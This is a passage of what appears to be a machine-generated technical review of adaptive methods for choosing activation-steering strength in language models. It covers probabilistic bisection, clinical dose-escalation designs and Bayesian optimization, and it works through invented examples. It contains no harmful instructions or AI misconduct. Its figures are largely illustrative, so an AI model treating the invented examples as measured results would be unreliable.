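3. Multiply the probabilities on the side the answer favors by 2*p*, and those on the other side by 2(1 − *p*).

The total probability stays at 1 because each side had half of it before the update. With *p* = 0.7, the multipliers are 1.4 and 0.6. The invented run below starts with every strength from 0 to 0.8 equally likely.

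| Test | Strength | Answer | Probability that the target is lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | Too strong | 70% |
| 2 | 0.286 | Too weak | 30% |
| 3 | 0.367 | Too strong | 70% |
| 4 | 0.309 | – | 50% before the answer |

If the first answer was wrong, later answers can shift the probability back above 0.4. The method needs only the value of *p*, whereas QUEST also needs the shape of the dose curve. Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman (2012) proved in *Twenty Questions with Noise* that always choosing the question that most reduces uncertainty at the next step is also the best policy over a whole search. A generalized form of Horstein's method is one such policy.

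Waeber, Frazier and Henderson proved in 2013 that the error shrinks geometrically, or by a constant factor per test on average. *Probabilistic Bisection Algorithm Provably Achieves Exponential Convergence* (2026) also proves a geometric rate. It describes the rate as unclear before its own proof, but Frazier and colleagues treat it as already known. The factor depends on *p*. Based on the information in each answer, narrowing the range by a factor of 256 takes about 15 tests when *p* is 0.9 and about 67 when it is 0.7.

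### When the answers become coin flips

The geometric rate requires *p* to be the same at every strength, but on a dose curve *p* varies with strength. Suppose the target is 50% incoherence and each answer comes from one output, with an incoherent output meaning "too strong". In the example, the answer is correct 90% of the time at 0.6, 65% at 0.5 and 70% at 0.4. At 0.46, close to the target, it is no better than chance. A search that assumes *p* = 0.7 everywhere still counts the answers there as evidence, so its distribution keeps narrowing even though they provide no information.

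Frazier and colleagues repair this by generating outputs at one strength until the direction is clear. They add 1 for each answer of "too weak" and subtract 1 for each "too strong", and stop when the total after *m* outputs is at least this far from zero:

√(2*m* × (ln(*m* + 1) − ln γ))

The chance of a wrong decision is then at most γ/2, whatever the strength. Statisticians call this a test of power one, because it always eventually reaches a decision unless the strength is exactly on target. With γ = 0.2, which limits the error rate to 10%, the test needs at least eight outputs even if all of them agree. In the example, it takes roughly 75 outputs at strength 0.4, 150 at 0.5 and 13 at 0.6. At a strength where 45% of outputs are incoherent, it takes about 1,800.

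The error still shrinks geometrically with the number of strengths tested, but the number of outputs each test needs grows without limit as the search approaches the target. Frazier and colleagues prove that the error shrinks at a rate arbitrarily close to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the total number of outputs, and suspect that the true rate is slightly slower than that of stochastic approximation. They still see practical advantages in bisection, which has fewer settings to tune, shows the remaining uncertainty, and seems easier to run in parallel. In a steering search, it would be sensible to cap the number of outputs per strength, since a very long test is a sign that the strength is near the target.

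Yu and colleagues show that bisection wastes outputs near the target, because each time the distance to the target halves, a reliable test needs about four times as many outputs, multiplied by an extra factor that keeps growing. Once the range is narrow, their algorithm stops halving it. Instead, it draws a straight line between the rates measured at the two ends and tests the strength at which the line crosses the target. This method reaches the minimum variance without requiring the slope in advance, and it gives a confidence interval that is valid whenever the researcher stops.

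Bisection works best when the incoherence rate jumps past the target at a single strength, as it may for the concepts that go abruptly from no effect to collapse. Answers on either side of the jump then stay reliable however close the search gets. In this case, the error of the Robbins–Monro rule shrinks like 1/*n*, while that of the algorithm by Yu and colleagues shrinks almost like *e*^(−√*n*). These are long-run rates, so they do not guarantee an advantage with 50 outputs.

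### The bimodal trap

Bisection can also converge to the wrong strength, especially when scores are bimodal. McKenzie and colleagues used probabilistic bisection to look for the strength at which answers average 30 out of 100. If intact answers score 90 and derailed ones 0, as in the earlier example, an average of 30 means that two thirds of the answers are derailed.

Now suppose the search generates one answer per test and checks whether its score is under 30, which happens exactly when the answer is derailed. "Too strong" and "too weak" are equally likely results when half the answers are derailed, so the search settles at that strength, where the average score is 45. A cutoff of 10 or 80 would give the same result, because no answer scores between 0 and 90. If the derailed share followed the incoherence curve in the invented example, the search would end at a strength of 0.46 instead of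 0.51.

Between those two strengths, the answers are wrong more often than they are right. Where 60% of outputs are derailed, the average is 36 and the strength should go up, but 60% of single scores indicate that it should go down. Frazier and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each answer is correct more than half the time, which holds for normally distributed noise. *Probabilistic Bisection Search for Stochastic Root Finding*, an earlier talk by Waeber, Frazier and Henderson, describes the noise as having "zero mean (median)", and the two are the same when noise is symmetric. With bimodal scores, a search based on the signs of single scores finds the strength where the median crosses 30 instead of the strength where the mean does. Scoring more outputs does not help, because the test of power one counts signs, so more scores only strengthen the evidence for the wrong direction.

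The same problem affects a 10% incoherence target. A strength of 0.4, where 30% of outputs are incoherent, is too strong, but a single output is coherent 70% of the time, which gives the label "too weak". Bisection on single labels finds the 50% point whatever the target.

One fix is to average a batch of scores and compare the average with 30. The table shows where the search settles for different batch sizes.

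| Answers per test | "Too strong" if the number of intact answers is | Average score where the search settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 45 |
| 2 | 0 | 26 |
| 5 | 0 or 1 | 28 |
| 10 | 3 or fewer | 32 |
| 20 | 6 or fewer | 30 |

A batch of five removes most of the bias and uses five times as many outputs per test. It also makes each answer more reliable. Where the average is 36, a batch of five gives the correct direction 66% of the time, compared with 40% for a single score. Where the average is 45, the figures are 81% and 50%.

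A sequential test can also work by adding up the distances from 30 instead of the signs, as the test by Yu and colleagues does. At an average of 45, with an error limit of 10%, their stopping rule needs roughly 220 answers, while a fixed batch of 15 would be correct 94% of the time. The sequential test needs more answers because it has to protect against errors at every distance from the target, however small. A small miss does little harm when choosing a steering strength, so fixed batches are usually the better choice.

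The Robbins–Monro rule avoids the trap without batching because it uses the size of each score. An intact answer scores 60 points above the target and raises the strength by 60 times the gain, while a derailed answer scores 30 points below it and lowers the strength by 30 times the gain. These changes cancel out on average when derailed answers are twice as common as intact ones, which is where the average score equals the target of 30.

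Bisection can also use single outputs if it weights the two labels differently. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2024) does this for any target rate. If the target is two thirds derailed, with a tolerance of ten percentage points, a derailed answer is 1.35 times as likely at the upper limit (76.7%) as at the lower limit (56.7%), and an intact answer is 1.86 times as likely at the lower limit. Updating by these ratios makes one intact answer count about as much as two derailed ones. The algorithm also tests a point slightly away from the median and adds a final check, because the most likely candidate is not always a good one.

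The number of outputs it needs is roughly

2 × target × (1 − target) ÷ tolerance² × ln(number of candidate strengths)

plus smaller terms. With 50 candidates and a tolerance of five percentage points, that is about 280 outputs for a 10% target and 780 for a 50% target. These figures are high because they cover the worst case, in which every candidate's rate is right at the edge of the tolerance. In experiments with a billion candidates, the algorithm used 2.3 times fewer samples than ordinary bisection with repeated tests. Gretta and Price report an advantage from 1,000 candidates upward, so for a few dozen steering strengths, repeating each test may work about as well.

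## Dose-escalation designs from clinical trials

The searches described so far treat tests that are too strong or too weak as equally acceptable. Cancer doctors cannot do this in a phase I trial, which is usually the first test of a new drug in people. Too high a dose can seriously injure a patient, and too low a dose leaves a very ill patient without useful treatment. Statisticians have therefore developed separate rules for choosing each patient's dose from earlier results.

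Most of these rules look for the maximum tolerated dose, at which a chosen share of patients have a dose-limiting toxicity, meaning a side effect too severe to accept. The share is often between 20% and 35%, according to Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019), in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*. The terms carry over to steering as follows:

| Clinical trial | Steering |
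|---|---|
| Dose-limiting toxicity | Incoherent output |
| Efficacy | Target behavior |
| Patient | One output, from a new prompt |
| Target toxicity level | Incoherence limit, such as 10% |
| Maximum tolerated dose | Threshold target |

In activation steering, a patient is more like a prompt than like one of several outputs from the same prompt. *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs* (O'Quigley and Conaway, 2010) describes the usual assumption that each patient has a personal threshold and experiences toxicity at every dose above it. Prompts would behave the same way if each one's probability of a bad output rose steeply with steering strength.

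Steering researchers use terms from medicine but, as far as the published literature shows, have not used dose-escalation designs. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) compares models by the dose that produces half the maximum effect, a standard measure in pharmacology. *Persona Dosing* (2026) comes closest to a dose-finding method. It measures how strongly a trait appears at each setting in a grid, fits a rising curve by isotonic regression and uses the curve to find the setting for any requested score. The grid does not adapt to the results, so the evidence for adaptive designs comes from clinical trials and simulations.

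### The 3+3 rule

The traditional design needs no statistical model. Wheeler and colleagues give the rule, which in steering terms goes like this:

1. Generate three outputs at the lowest strength.
2. If none is incoherent, move up one strength and repeat.
3. If exactly one is incoherent, generate three more at the same strength. Move up if those three are all coherent.
4. If two or more are incoherent, among either the first three or all six, stop and choose the strength below.

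At an incoherence rate *p*, the chance of moving up is

(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² × (1 − *p*)³

The first term covers three coherent outputs, and the second covers one incoherent output followed by three coherent ones. Applied to the invented example from the first section, the formula gives these results:

| Relative strength | Incoherence rate | Chance of moving up | Chance of being the final choice |
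|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 99.9% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 3% | 99.0% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 90.6% | 45% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 49.4% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 5.3% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 90% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

The rule selects 0.3 and 0.4 almost equally often, although the incoherence rate is three times as high at 0.4. It also does not account for what rate is acceptable, so a researcher with a 10% limit and one with a 30% limit would get the same answer.

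The rule uses about 16 outputs on average, and about 40% of them come from strengths 0.1 and 0.2, where almost nothing goes wrong. It bases each decision only on the outputs at the current strength, at most six of them. It still moves up when one of six outputs is incoherent, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of incoherent outputs then runs from 0.4% to 64%.

*Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (2020) reports an "overwhelming consensus" among statisticians that better designs should replace 3+3. Paoletti, Ezzalfani and Le Tourneau (2015) wrote a "requiem" for the design in *Statistical controversies in clinical research*. *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* (Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues, 2012) found that 49% of 84 first-in-human trials of targeted cancer drugs used 3+3, while 7% used a version of the model-based method described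 next. Wheeler and colleagues attribute doctors' continued use of 3+3 to a shortage of expertise and easy-to-use software, and to their fear that they could not overrule a model.

### Continual reassessment

O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed the leading alternative in *Continual reassessment method* (1990). Before the trial, doctors guess the toxicity rate at each dose. A one-parameter curve then lets the data shift all the guesses up or down together. A common choice is

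rate at a dose = (guess for that dose)^*a*

If *a* is 1, the guesses were right. An *a* below 1 means every dose is more toxic than expected, and an *a* above 1 means every dose is safer. After each patient or small group, the method updates the probabilities of the possible values of *a*, uses them to compute an average toxicity rate for each dose, and gives the next patient the dose whose average is nearest the target.

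Suppose a steering search has a target incoherence rate of 10%. The guessed rates at strengths 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 are 5%, 10%, 20% and 35%, and *a* can be 0.5, 1 or 2, each equally likely at the start. The search begins at 0.3, where the guess equals the target. The true rates are those of the invented example, so the guess is right at 0.3 but too low at 0.4, where the true rate is 30%. Suppose none of the first ten outputs at 0.3 is incoherent, which happens 35% of the time. The search then moves to 0.4, where three of ten outputs are incoherent.

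| *a* | Rate at 0.3 | Rate at 0.4 | Probability at the start | After 0 of 10 at 0.3 | After 3 of 10 at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 45% | 33% | 2% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 33% | 27% | 89% |
| 2 | 1% | 4% | 33% | 71% | 7% |

The chance of ten coherent outputs at 0.3 is 2% if *a* is 0.5, 35% if it is 1 and 90% if it is 2. Multiplying the prior probability of each value of *a* by its chance, then rescaling to add up to 100%, gives the fifth column. The average rate of incoherent outputs is then 4.0% at 0.3, 9.1% at 0.4 and 19.3% at 0.5, so the next batch is run at 0.4. After three incoherent outputs there, the averages are 5.5% at 0.2, 10.4% at 0.3 and 20.1% at 0.4, so the search returns to 0.3.

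The estimate at 0.4 is still ten percentage points too low, but the chosen strength is correct. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher argued that the shape of the whole curve matters little in these trials, and that the model only has to be roughly right near the target. A single parameter is enough for that. O'Quigley and Conaway explain that adding a second can cause problems, because the method eventually tests only one dose, and results from one dose cannot determine two parameters.

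A simulated trial with a 20% target toxicity rate shows how much uncertainty remains. The first nine patients, three at each of the lowest three doses, had two toxicities, both at the third dose. The best-fitting *a* was 0.715, which raised the estimated toxicity rate for the second dose from 7% to 14.9%, the closest to the target. The remaining seven patients all received that dose. At the end of the trial, its estimated rate was 21.2%, close to the true 22%, but the 90% confidence interval ran from 7% to 39%.

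With so little data, the prior guesses largely determine how aggressively the method changes the dose. In a leukemia trial that Wheeler and colleagues describe, three patients tolerated the lowest of five doses, and the model recommended jumping to the highest. The doctors gave the middle dose instead. *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (Oron and Hoff, 2012) describes a trial with 15 dose levels in which sixteen patients had no severe side effects at the first four levels. The next two patients received the seventh level and both had severe side effects, yet the model recommended the ninth because the sixteen good results at low doses outweighed the two bad ones. The investigators paused the trial and rebuilt the model.

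One practical advantage of a fitted curve over a staircase is that researchers can correct old labels. In a trial of the cancer drug rViscumin, the safety committee decided after 26 patients that the first recorded toxicity should not have counted, and used revised estimates to choose the next dose. A steering researcher who improves the judge's prompt midway can likewise relabel the earlier outputs and refit the curve. Relabeling can't change the path a staircase has already taken, because the old labels determined which strengths it tested.

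### Overdose control

Continual reassessment aims for the target rate and can easily land above it. Babb, Rogatko and Zacks published a more cautious design in 1998, called escalation with overdose control. It computes a probability distribution for the maximum tolerated dose and picks the next dose so that the chance of exceeding the maximum is a fixed number, often 25%. (The designers call this number α, the usual symbol for steering strength, so *f* stands for it here.)

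*Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2010) shows that limiting the chance of an overdose to *f* is the best choice for someone who considers an overdose (1 − *f*)/*f* times as bad as an underdose of the same size. With *f* = 25%, an overdose is three times as bad. In the worked example, after ten coherent outputs at strength 0.3, there is a 29% chance that the rate of incoherent outputs at 0.4 is above 10%. This exceeds the 25% limit, so overdose control stays at 0.3, while continual reassessment moves up to 0.4.

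Many trials start with a low *f* and raise it as the uncertainty shrinks. Tighiouart and Rogatko report a trial that began in 1999, with doses from 60 to 600 mg/m² and a target of one third. It raised *f* from 30% to 50%. At 50%, the next dose is the median of the distribution, the same point that probabilistic bisection tests. After 33 patients, the median was 328 mg/m², and the 95% interval still ran from 160.5 to 536.1 mg/m².

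Tighiouart and Rogatko summarize simulations by Chu, Lin and Shih that compared overdose control with continual reassessment. As expected, overdose control gave fewer patients too high a dose, but with a fixed *f* it was slower to find the right dose. Raising *f* during the trial recovered most of the lost speed. Overdose control treats the dose as continuous, and *Comparison between continuous and discrete doses using Escalation With Overdose Control* (2017) explains that it needs an extra rounding step when a trial has only a few fixed doses. Steering could skip that step because its strength can vary continuously.

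### BOIN

The simplest modern design, now called BOIN (Bayesian optimal interval), uses a table of decisions instead of a curve. *Bayesian Decision-optimal Interval Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials* (Liu and Yuan, 2013) describes the design, which compares the observed toxicity rate at the current dose with two fixed boundaries. The dose goes up one level if the rate is at or below the lower boundary, goes down if it is at or above the upper boundary, and otherwise stays the same.

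To set the boundaries, researchers choose three rates: the target φ, a rate φ₁ low enough that the dose should go up, and a rate φ₂ high enough that it should go down. If the three are equally likely beforehand, these boundaries minimize the chance of a wrong decision:

lower boundary = ln[(1 − φ₁) ÷ (1 − φ)] ÷ ln[φ(1 − φ₁) ÷ (φ₁(1 − φ))]

upper boundary = ln[(1 − φ) ÷ (1 − φ₂)] ÷ ln[φ₂(1 − φ) ÷ (φ(1 − φ₂))]

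The data fit φ₁ and φ equally well at the lower boundary, and φ and φ₂ equally well at the upper boundary. Neither boundary depends on how many patients have received the dose.

For a 30% target, *Adaptive design for identifying maximum tolerated dose early to accelerate dose-finding trial* gives boundaries of 0.236 and 0.358. Setting φ₁ to 60% of the target and φ₂ to 140% reproduces them. The same proportions for a 10% target give φ₁ = 6%, φ₂ = 14% and boundaries of 0.078 and 0.119, which lead to these decisions:

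| Outputs at the current strength | Raise if incoherent outputs number | Stay if they number | Lower if they number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | – | 1 or more |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 or more |
| 20 | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
| 50 | 3 or fewer | 4 or 5 | 6 or more |

With fewer than nine outputs, the rule never keeps the strength the same, because a single incoherent output puts the rate above 0.119. Groups of three, common in trials, are therefore too small for a 10% target. Batches of ten work better, but the strength still changes often. At a strength of 0.3, where the true rate is exactly 10%, the first batch leaves the strength unchanged 39% of the time, raises it 35% and lowers it 26%.

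Even with 100 outputs, the design would stay at that strength only half the time, because the interval is barely four percentage points wide. A researcher who would accept any rate between 5% and 20% can use those two rates as φ₁ and φ₂. The boundaries then become 0.072 and 0.145, and with 100 outputs the design stays 72% of the time.

### How the designs compare

Studies mostly favor these newer designs over 3+3. Wheeler and colleagues cite several in which continual reassessment chose the right dose more often than 3+3 and treated more patients near that dose. *Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials* cites a comparison in which continual reassessment reached its recommended dose with a median of three to four fewer patients. According to *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions*, BOIN performs at least as well as continual reassessment.

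Oron and Hoff found little difference between the newer designs and a proper staircase. They simulated 2,000 trials, each with its own random dose curve, seven doses, 25 patients and a 30% target. Their interval design was a predecessor of BOIN that keeps the same dose when the observed rate is between 20% and 40%. Their staircase was the *k*-in-a-row rule with *k* = 2.

| Share of simulated trials | Continual reassessment | Interval design | Staircase |
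|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct dose | 53.0% | 51.4% | 51.3% |
| Gave the correct dose to at least half the patients | 43.3% | 39.9% | 11.9% |
| Gave it to fewer patients than an even split would | 29.4% | 29.4% | 13.7% |
| Had more than nine toxicities | 5.1% | 10.3% | 2.7% |

With only four doses, the three designs selected the correct dose in 75% to 78% of trials. The number of candidate doses affected accuracy far more than the choice among these designs.

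The clear difference between the designs is how many patients received the correct dose. Continual reassessment and the interval design either settled on that dose or missed it, while the staircase spread its tests over several doses. Patients are treated in order to receive the right dose, but an output generated at the right steering strength is useful only for the information it provides. Continual reassessment therefore loses its main advantage over a staircase in a steering search.

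Oron and Hoff also found that the outcome depended heavily on which patients came first. They shuffled the order of a fixed set of 32 patient thresholds 1,000 times, and the outcomes varied nearly as much as when they used new patients each time. A few early results could fix the dose for the rest of the trial. About half the runs of continual reassessment had given the same dose five times in a row by the eighth group of two patients, and those runs were no more likely to have found the correct dose. A steering search that stops when the strength no longer changes could likewise settle on the wrong strength. Large first batches drawn from many prompts would reduce this risk.

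The prior can matter even more. When the highest dose was the correct one, continual reassessment with a prior that strongly favored low doses chose it in 7% of trials with 32 patients. A more neutral prior raised that to 41%, and the staircase reached 55%. The best α for steering can differ 20-fold between types of vector, so a confident prior carried over from another vector would be risky.

### Weighing two outcomes

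All these designs use only data on harm. They assume that a higher dose always works better, so the best dose is the highest one that patients tolerate. Other designs also use data on whether the treatment works, so they are closer to a search for the peak of the success curve.

O'Quigley and Conaway define the most successful dose as the one with the lowest chance of failure, whether from toxicity or from lack of effect. In steering terms this is exactly the peak target. The success rate is the product of two simpler quantities:

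success rate = (share of coherent outputs) × (share of those that show the behavior)

In the invented example, at a strength of 0.4, 70% of outputs are coherent and 79% of those show the behavior, so 55% of all outputs do both. From 0.1 to 0.5, the coherent share falls from 99% to 35%, and the share of coherent outputs that show the behavior rises from 4% to 86%. Because each share only rises or only falls over that range, a search can fit a simple curve to each and multiply the two instead of fitting a peak directly.

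EffTox, which Thall and Cook published in 2004, accepts three possible outcomes per patient, and these match under-steered, successful and incoherent. It also allows efficacy to fall at high doses. Doctors first set a minimum efficacy rate and a maximum toxicity rate, and the design excludes doses that probably violate either one. Doctors also specify combinations of efficacy and toxicity that they consider equally good. EffTox draws curves through these combinations and gives the next patients the dose on the best curve.

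BOIN12, a 2020 extension of BOIN, scores outcomes from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), with doctors setting the scores in between. If the toxicity rate at the current dose reaches the upper boundary, the design lowers the dose. Otherwise it compares the current dose with the doses just above and below it and picks the one most likely to have a high average score. Once enough patients have received the current dose, a higher dose is eligible only if the toxicity rate is at or below the lower boundary.

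For steering, the researcher only has to choose the value of an under-steered output, on a scale where an incoherent output is worth 0 and a success is worth 100. The table shows average scores in the invented example.

| Relative strength | Under-steered output worth 0 | Under-steered output worth 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 42 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 51 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 66 |
| 0.4 | 55 | 61 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 32 |
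| 0.6 | 8 | 9 |

A strength of 0.4 is best if an unchanged answer is worthless, and 0.3 is best if it is worth more than 20 points. The lower strength makes sense for making a chatbot sound slightly more cheerful, because an unchanged answer is almost as good as a success. The higher strength suits a researcher collecting examples of a rare behavior, who can use an unchanged answer no more than a broken one.

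Scoring this way makes the goal explicit but does not greatly reduce the number of outputs the search needs. With under-steered outputs worth 40 points, separating strengths 0.3 and 0.4 by two standard errors takes about 530 outputs at each strength, versus about 800 with the plain success rate.

### From the highest tolerated dose to an optimized dose

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now wants cancer drug developers to look beyond the maximum tolerated dose when they choose a dosage. FDA's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024) explains that using the maximum tolerated dose suited chemotherapy drugs, which had steep dose-response curves and damaged healthy cells as well as the tumor. Patients accepted severe side effects because they had no better option. Many newer drugs act on a specific molecular pathway, and a lower dose may work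 about as well with fewer side effects. Patients may also take these drugs for months or years, so even mild side effects can make them stop treatment.

In nonbinding guidance, the FDA recommends comparing several doses before approval, preferably by assigning patients to them at random. The comparison should cover how well each dose works and how well patients tolerate it, including persistent mild symptoms. It does not have to be large enough to prove that one dose is better than another. The FDA also suggests considering whether to hide the dose from patients and investigators, since they may expect a higher dose to be more active.

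Steering has the same problem when the benefit levels off before the output breaks. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) steered models to reduce overconfidence, using strengths from 0.1 to 1 in six combinations of model and dataset. In most combinations, stated confidence matched accuracy best at a moderate strength, and the match leveled off or got worse at higher strengths.

Some steering methods use a maximum-tolerated-dose rule. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) takes a list of strengths and picks the largest one that keeps the model's next-token probabilities within a set distance of their unsteered values. The rule does not check whether a smaller strength would have worked as well. Several safety evaluations similarly use the largest strength that keeps the output coherent.

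In the invented example, a researcher who accepts 30% incoherence would choose a strength of 0.4 under such a rule. Reducing the strength to 0.3 lowers the success rate from 55% to 50% but removes two thirds of the incoherent outputs. Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose a two-step procedure whose second step allows this kind of choice. *Persona Dosing* similarly chooses the smallest strength when its fitted curve has a plateau.

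The FDA's point about mild side effects also applies to steering. A judge that labels only incoherence would miss the invented facts in the summaries Braun and colleagues studied, much as a trial that counts only severe toxicities misses months of low-grade nausea.

### How far the analogy holds

The caution in these designs slows the search and has little benefit in steering. Oron and Hoff describe a trial in which continual reassessment jumped from the third dose to the sixth after six patients had no severe side effects. Three of the next four patients had severe side effects, and by the end of the trial half of the 22 patients had experienced them. In a steering search, the same jump would have taken four outputs to show that the sixth strength was too high. There is no reason to start at the lowest strength, to avoid skipping levels, or to limit the chance of an overdose during the search.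 An exception is a steered agent with access to real email, files or money, whose mistakes could do damage outside the test.

Ethics also shaped which doses these designs test. O'Quigley and Conaway note that statisticians have many solutions to similar problems, but most are unsuitable for trials because every patient must get the best available dose. A steering researcher can use those solutions, including tests at strengths that nobody would deploy. O'Quigley and Conaway also describe a version of continual reassessment that picks at random between a dose just above the target and one just below it. This gives enough information to estimate a second parameter, such as the slope, and it raises no ethical problem in steering.

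Clinical trials also produce data much more slowly than steering experiments. A cycle of cancer treatment usually lasts three to six weeks, so researchers have to rely on results from a few dozen patients treated in sequence. A language model can process a hundred prompts in one batch. Adjusting the steering strength after every one to three responses, as trials do with patients, would leave most of that capacity unused. A steering version should therefore use large batches at several strengths and only a few rounds.

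The final choice of strength should be cautious, because users will see every incoherent output that strength produces, and some applications tolerate those badly. Tighiouart and Rogatko also recommend penalizing overestimates and underestimates differently when choosing the final dose. A steering researcher could search without this unequal penalty, then deploy a strength with only a 25% chance of exceeding the incoherence limit.

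The biggest drawback of copying a trial design is that it tests each prompt at only one strength. Trials compare separate groups because a dose changes the patient. A model that starts each conversation afresh can answer the same prompt at every strength, which removes differences between prompts from the comparison. Suppose each prompt goes from under-steered to successful to incoherent exactly once as the strength rises. Detecting the difference in incoherence between strengths 0.3 and 0.4 then takes about 16 prompts tested at both, instead of 30 separate prompts at each. The saving is much smaller for the success rate, about 720 prompts instead of 800, because some prompts become successful while others become incoherent.

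Statisticians judge trial designs against a hypothetical experiment in which every patient's exact threshold is known. Such an experiment is almost possible with prompts. Bisection over six strengths finds a prompt's breaking point, the lowest strength that makes its output incoherent, in at most three outputs. With 300 outputs, it would therefore locate the breaking points of 100 prompts, and the incoherence rate at every strength could be calculated from all 100. A grid that splits 300 outputs evenly across the six strengths has only 50 at each. The bisection calculation assumes that a prompt stays incoherent above its breaking point and that neither sampling nor the judge adds noise. Choosing the most likely token at each step removes the sampling noise, but too few single-prompt curves have been measured to say how often the other assumptions hold.

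## Experiments that ran adaptive search on language models

Researchers who have run adaptive searches on language models have mostly borrowed methods from computer science, including bisection, Bayesian optimization and trained classifiers. Some wanted a steering strength that produced a particular effect, such as a fixed level of coherence, and others wanted the highest score they could find.

### A separate strength for every feature

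McKenzie and colleagues counted how often a model broke off and restarted its answer while being steered toward an unrelated sparse-autoencoder feature. They asked 38 "explain how" questions and steered, for example, toward body positions during a question about probability. Weak steering gave the model nothing to recover from and strong steering left the text too broken to recover, so they needed many steering vectors to disturb the model about equally. They ran their probabilistic bisection separately for each feature, with a target score of 30 out of 100, and scored only the first attempt.

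With these separate strengths, Llama 3.3 70B made more than one attempt in 7.4% of 4,877 responses. When the team instead used one strength for all features, testing ten strengths with about 226 responses each, the rate peaked at 2.7%. They explain that a shared strength turns some features' output into gibberish and barely affects others. The gap between the two rates is about four standard errors, and it may understate the true difference because 2.7% is the highest of ten noisy rates. The comparison supports giving each feature its own strength, but it doesn't show that bisection was the best way to find those strengths. A separate grid search for each feature might have worked as well, using more compute.

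The appendix on calibration does not give the number of outputs per feature or the rule that turned scores into "too strong" or "too weak". The rule matters because bisection on single bimodal scores misses the target, settling at 45 instead of 30 in the earlier example. First attempts in the main experiment averaged 26.3, so the search does not seem to have made that error overall. However, features that missed the target in opposite directions could still cancel out in an average over thousands of responses.

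McKenzie and colleagues repeated the calibration whenever they changed the model. In one experiment, they fine-tuned several versions of Llama 3.1 8B on data with varying proportions of self-correction examples. They calibrated the steering strengths separately for each version, so that a version would not seem better at correcting itself just because the old strengths derailed it more or less often.

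### Comparing methods at equal coherence

One steering method can look better than another simply because its strength is higher. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) therefore compares methods at the same average coherence. It searches strengths from 0 to 10 by ordinary bisection. At each strength tested, the model gives ten answers to each of 20 questions, and a judge scores each of the 200 answers for coherence from 0 to 100. The search stops once the remaining range of strengths is narrower than 0.01, which takes at most 11 tests, or 2,200 answers.

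The final step interpolates between the nearest tests on either side of the coherence target. If the target is 80 and those tests have coherences of 84 and 76, with trait scores of 60 and 70, the estimated trait score at the target is 65.

Ordinary bisection cannot recover after discarding the wrong half of the range, but averaging 200 scores makes this mistake rare except close to the target, where it does little harm. If single scores have a standard deviation of 30, the average of 200 independent scores has a standard error of about 2 points. The real error is probably larger, because ten answers to the same question tend to be similar. Comparing an average with the target also avoids the problem caused by bimodal scores.

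The results below are for Qwen 2.5 7B, averaged over three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination). The last column uses the coherence the model reached when prompted to show the trait.

| Method | Trait score at coherence 80 | Trait score at prompting's coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 74.8 | 34.8 |
| Vector trained to make trait-showing answers likelier | 70.9 | 52.3 |
| Vector with a learned strength for each token | 87.2 | 61.5 |
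| Prompting | – | 71.6 |

The ranking of the first two methods in the table depends on the coherence level. Difference of means wins by four points at a coherence of 80 but loses by more than 17 at the other level, so a researcher who tested only one level would have reached the wrong general ranking. The third method still needs calibration, because a single α multiplies all of its token strengths.

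### How Bayesian optimization picks the next test

Bayesian optimization can search several settings at once, such as layer and strength, and unlike bisection, it doesn't need a curve that only rises or only falls. After each test, it fits a statistical model to all the results so far. The model predicts a score for every untested setting, with an uncertainty, and a formula uses both to choose the next test.

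A common formula is expected improvement, the average amount by which the next result would beat the best one so far, counting a worse result as zero. Suppose the best score so far is 54. One setting has a predicted score of 55 with a standard deviation of 2, and another has a predicted score of 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The expected improvements are 1.4 and 2.3, so the search tests the second setting, which has a lower predicted score but a better chance of a large gain.

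The tree-structured Parzen estimator reaches a similar choice by a different route. Instead of predicting the score of each setting, it looks at where the good and bad results came from:

1. Split the finished trials into a small group with the best scores and a group with the rest.
2. Replace each trial with a small bump centered on its setting, and add up the bumps in each group. This gives one curve for the good trials and one for the others.
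3. Test the setting where the first curve is highest relative to the second.

In an invented example with ten trials, the three best were at strengths 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, and the other seven were at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. Each trial's bump puts half its weight on that trial's strength and a quarter on each neighboring strength. At the ends of the range, where there is only one neighbor, the other quarter also goes on the trial's own strength.

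| Strength | Curve for good trials | Curve for the rest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 14% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 8% | 14% | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 33% | 11% | 3.1 |
| 0.4 | 42% | 11% | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 21% | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0% | 29% | 0 |

The next test is at 0.4. Real versions use bell-shaped bumps and add a broad background, so that no strength has a zero chance. In its usual form, the estimator builds separate curves for layer and for strength. It therefore has no way to represent the fact that one layer needs a higher strength than another. ("Tree-structured" refers to searches in which some settings exist only when others have certain values, which is not the case here.)

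### Fifty trials over layers and strengths

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, used this estimator to choose a layer and one of nine strengths for 20 concepts on three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Each search had 50 trials, and each trial scored the answers to 100 questions. On the two Gemma models, generating the answers for a trial took about four minutes and judging them took half a minute, so a full search took nearly four hours.

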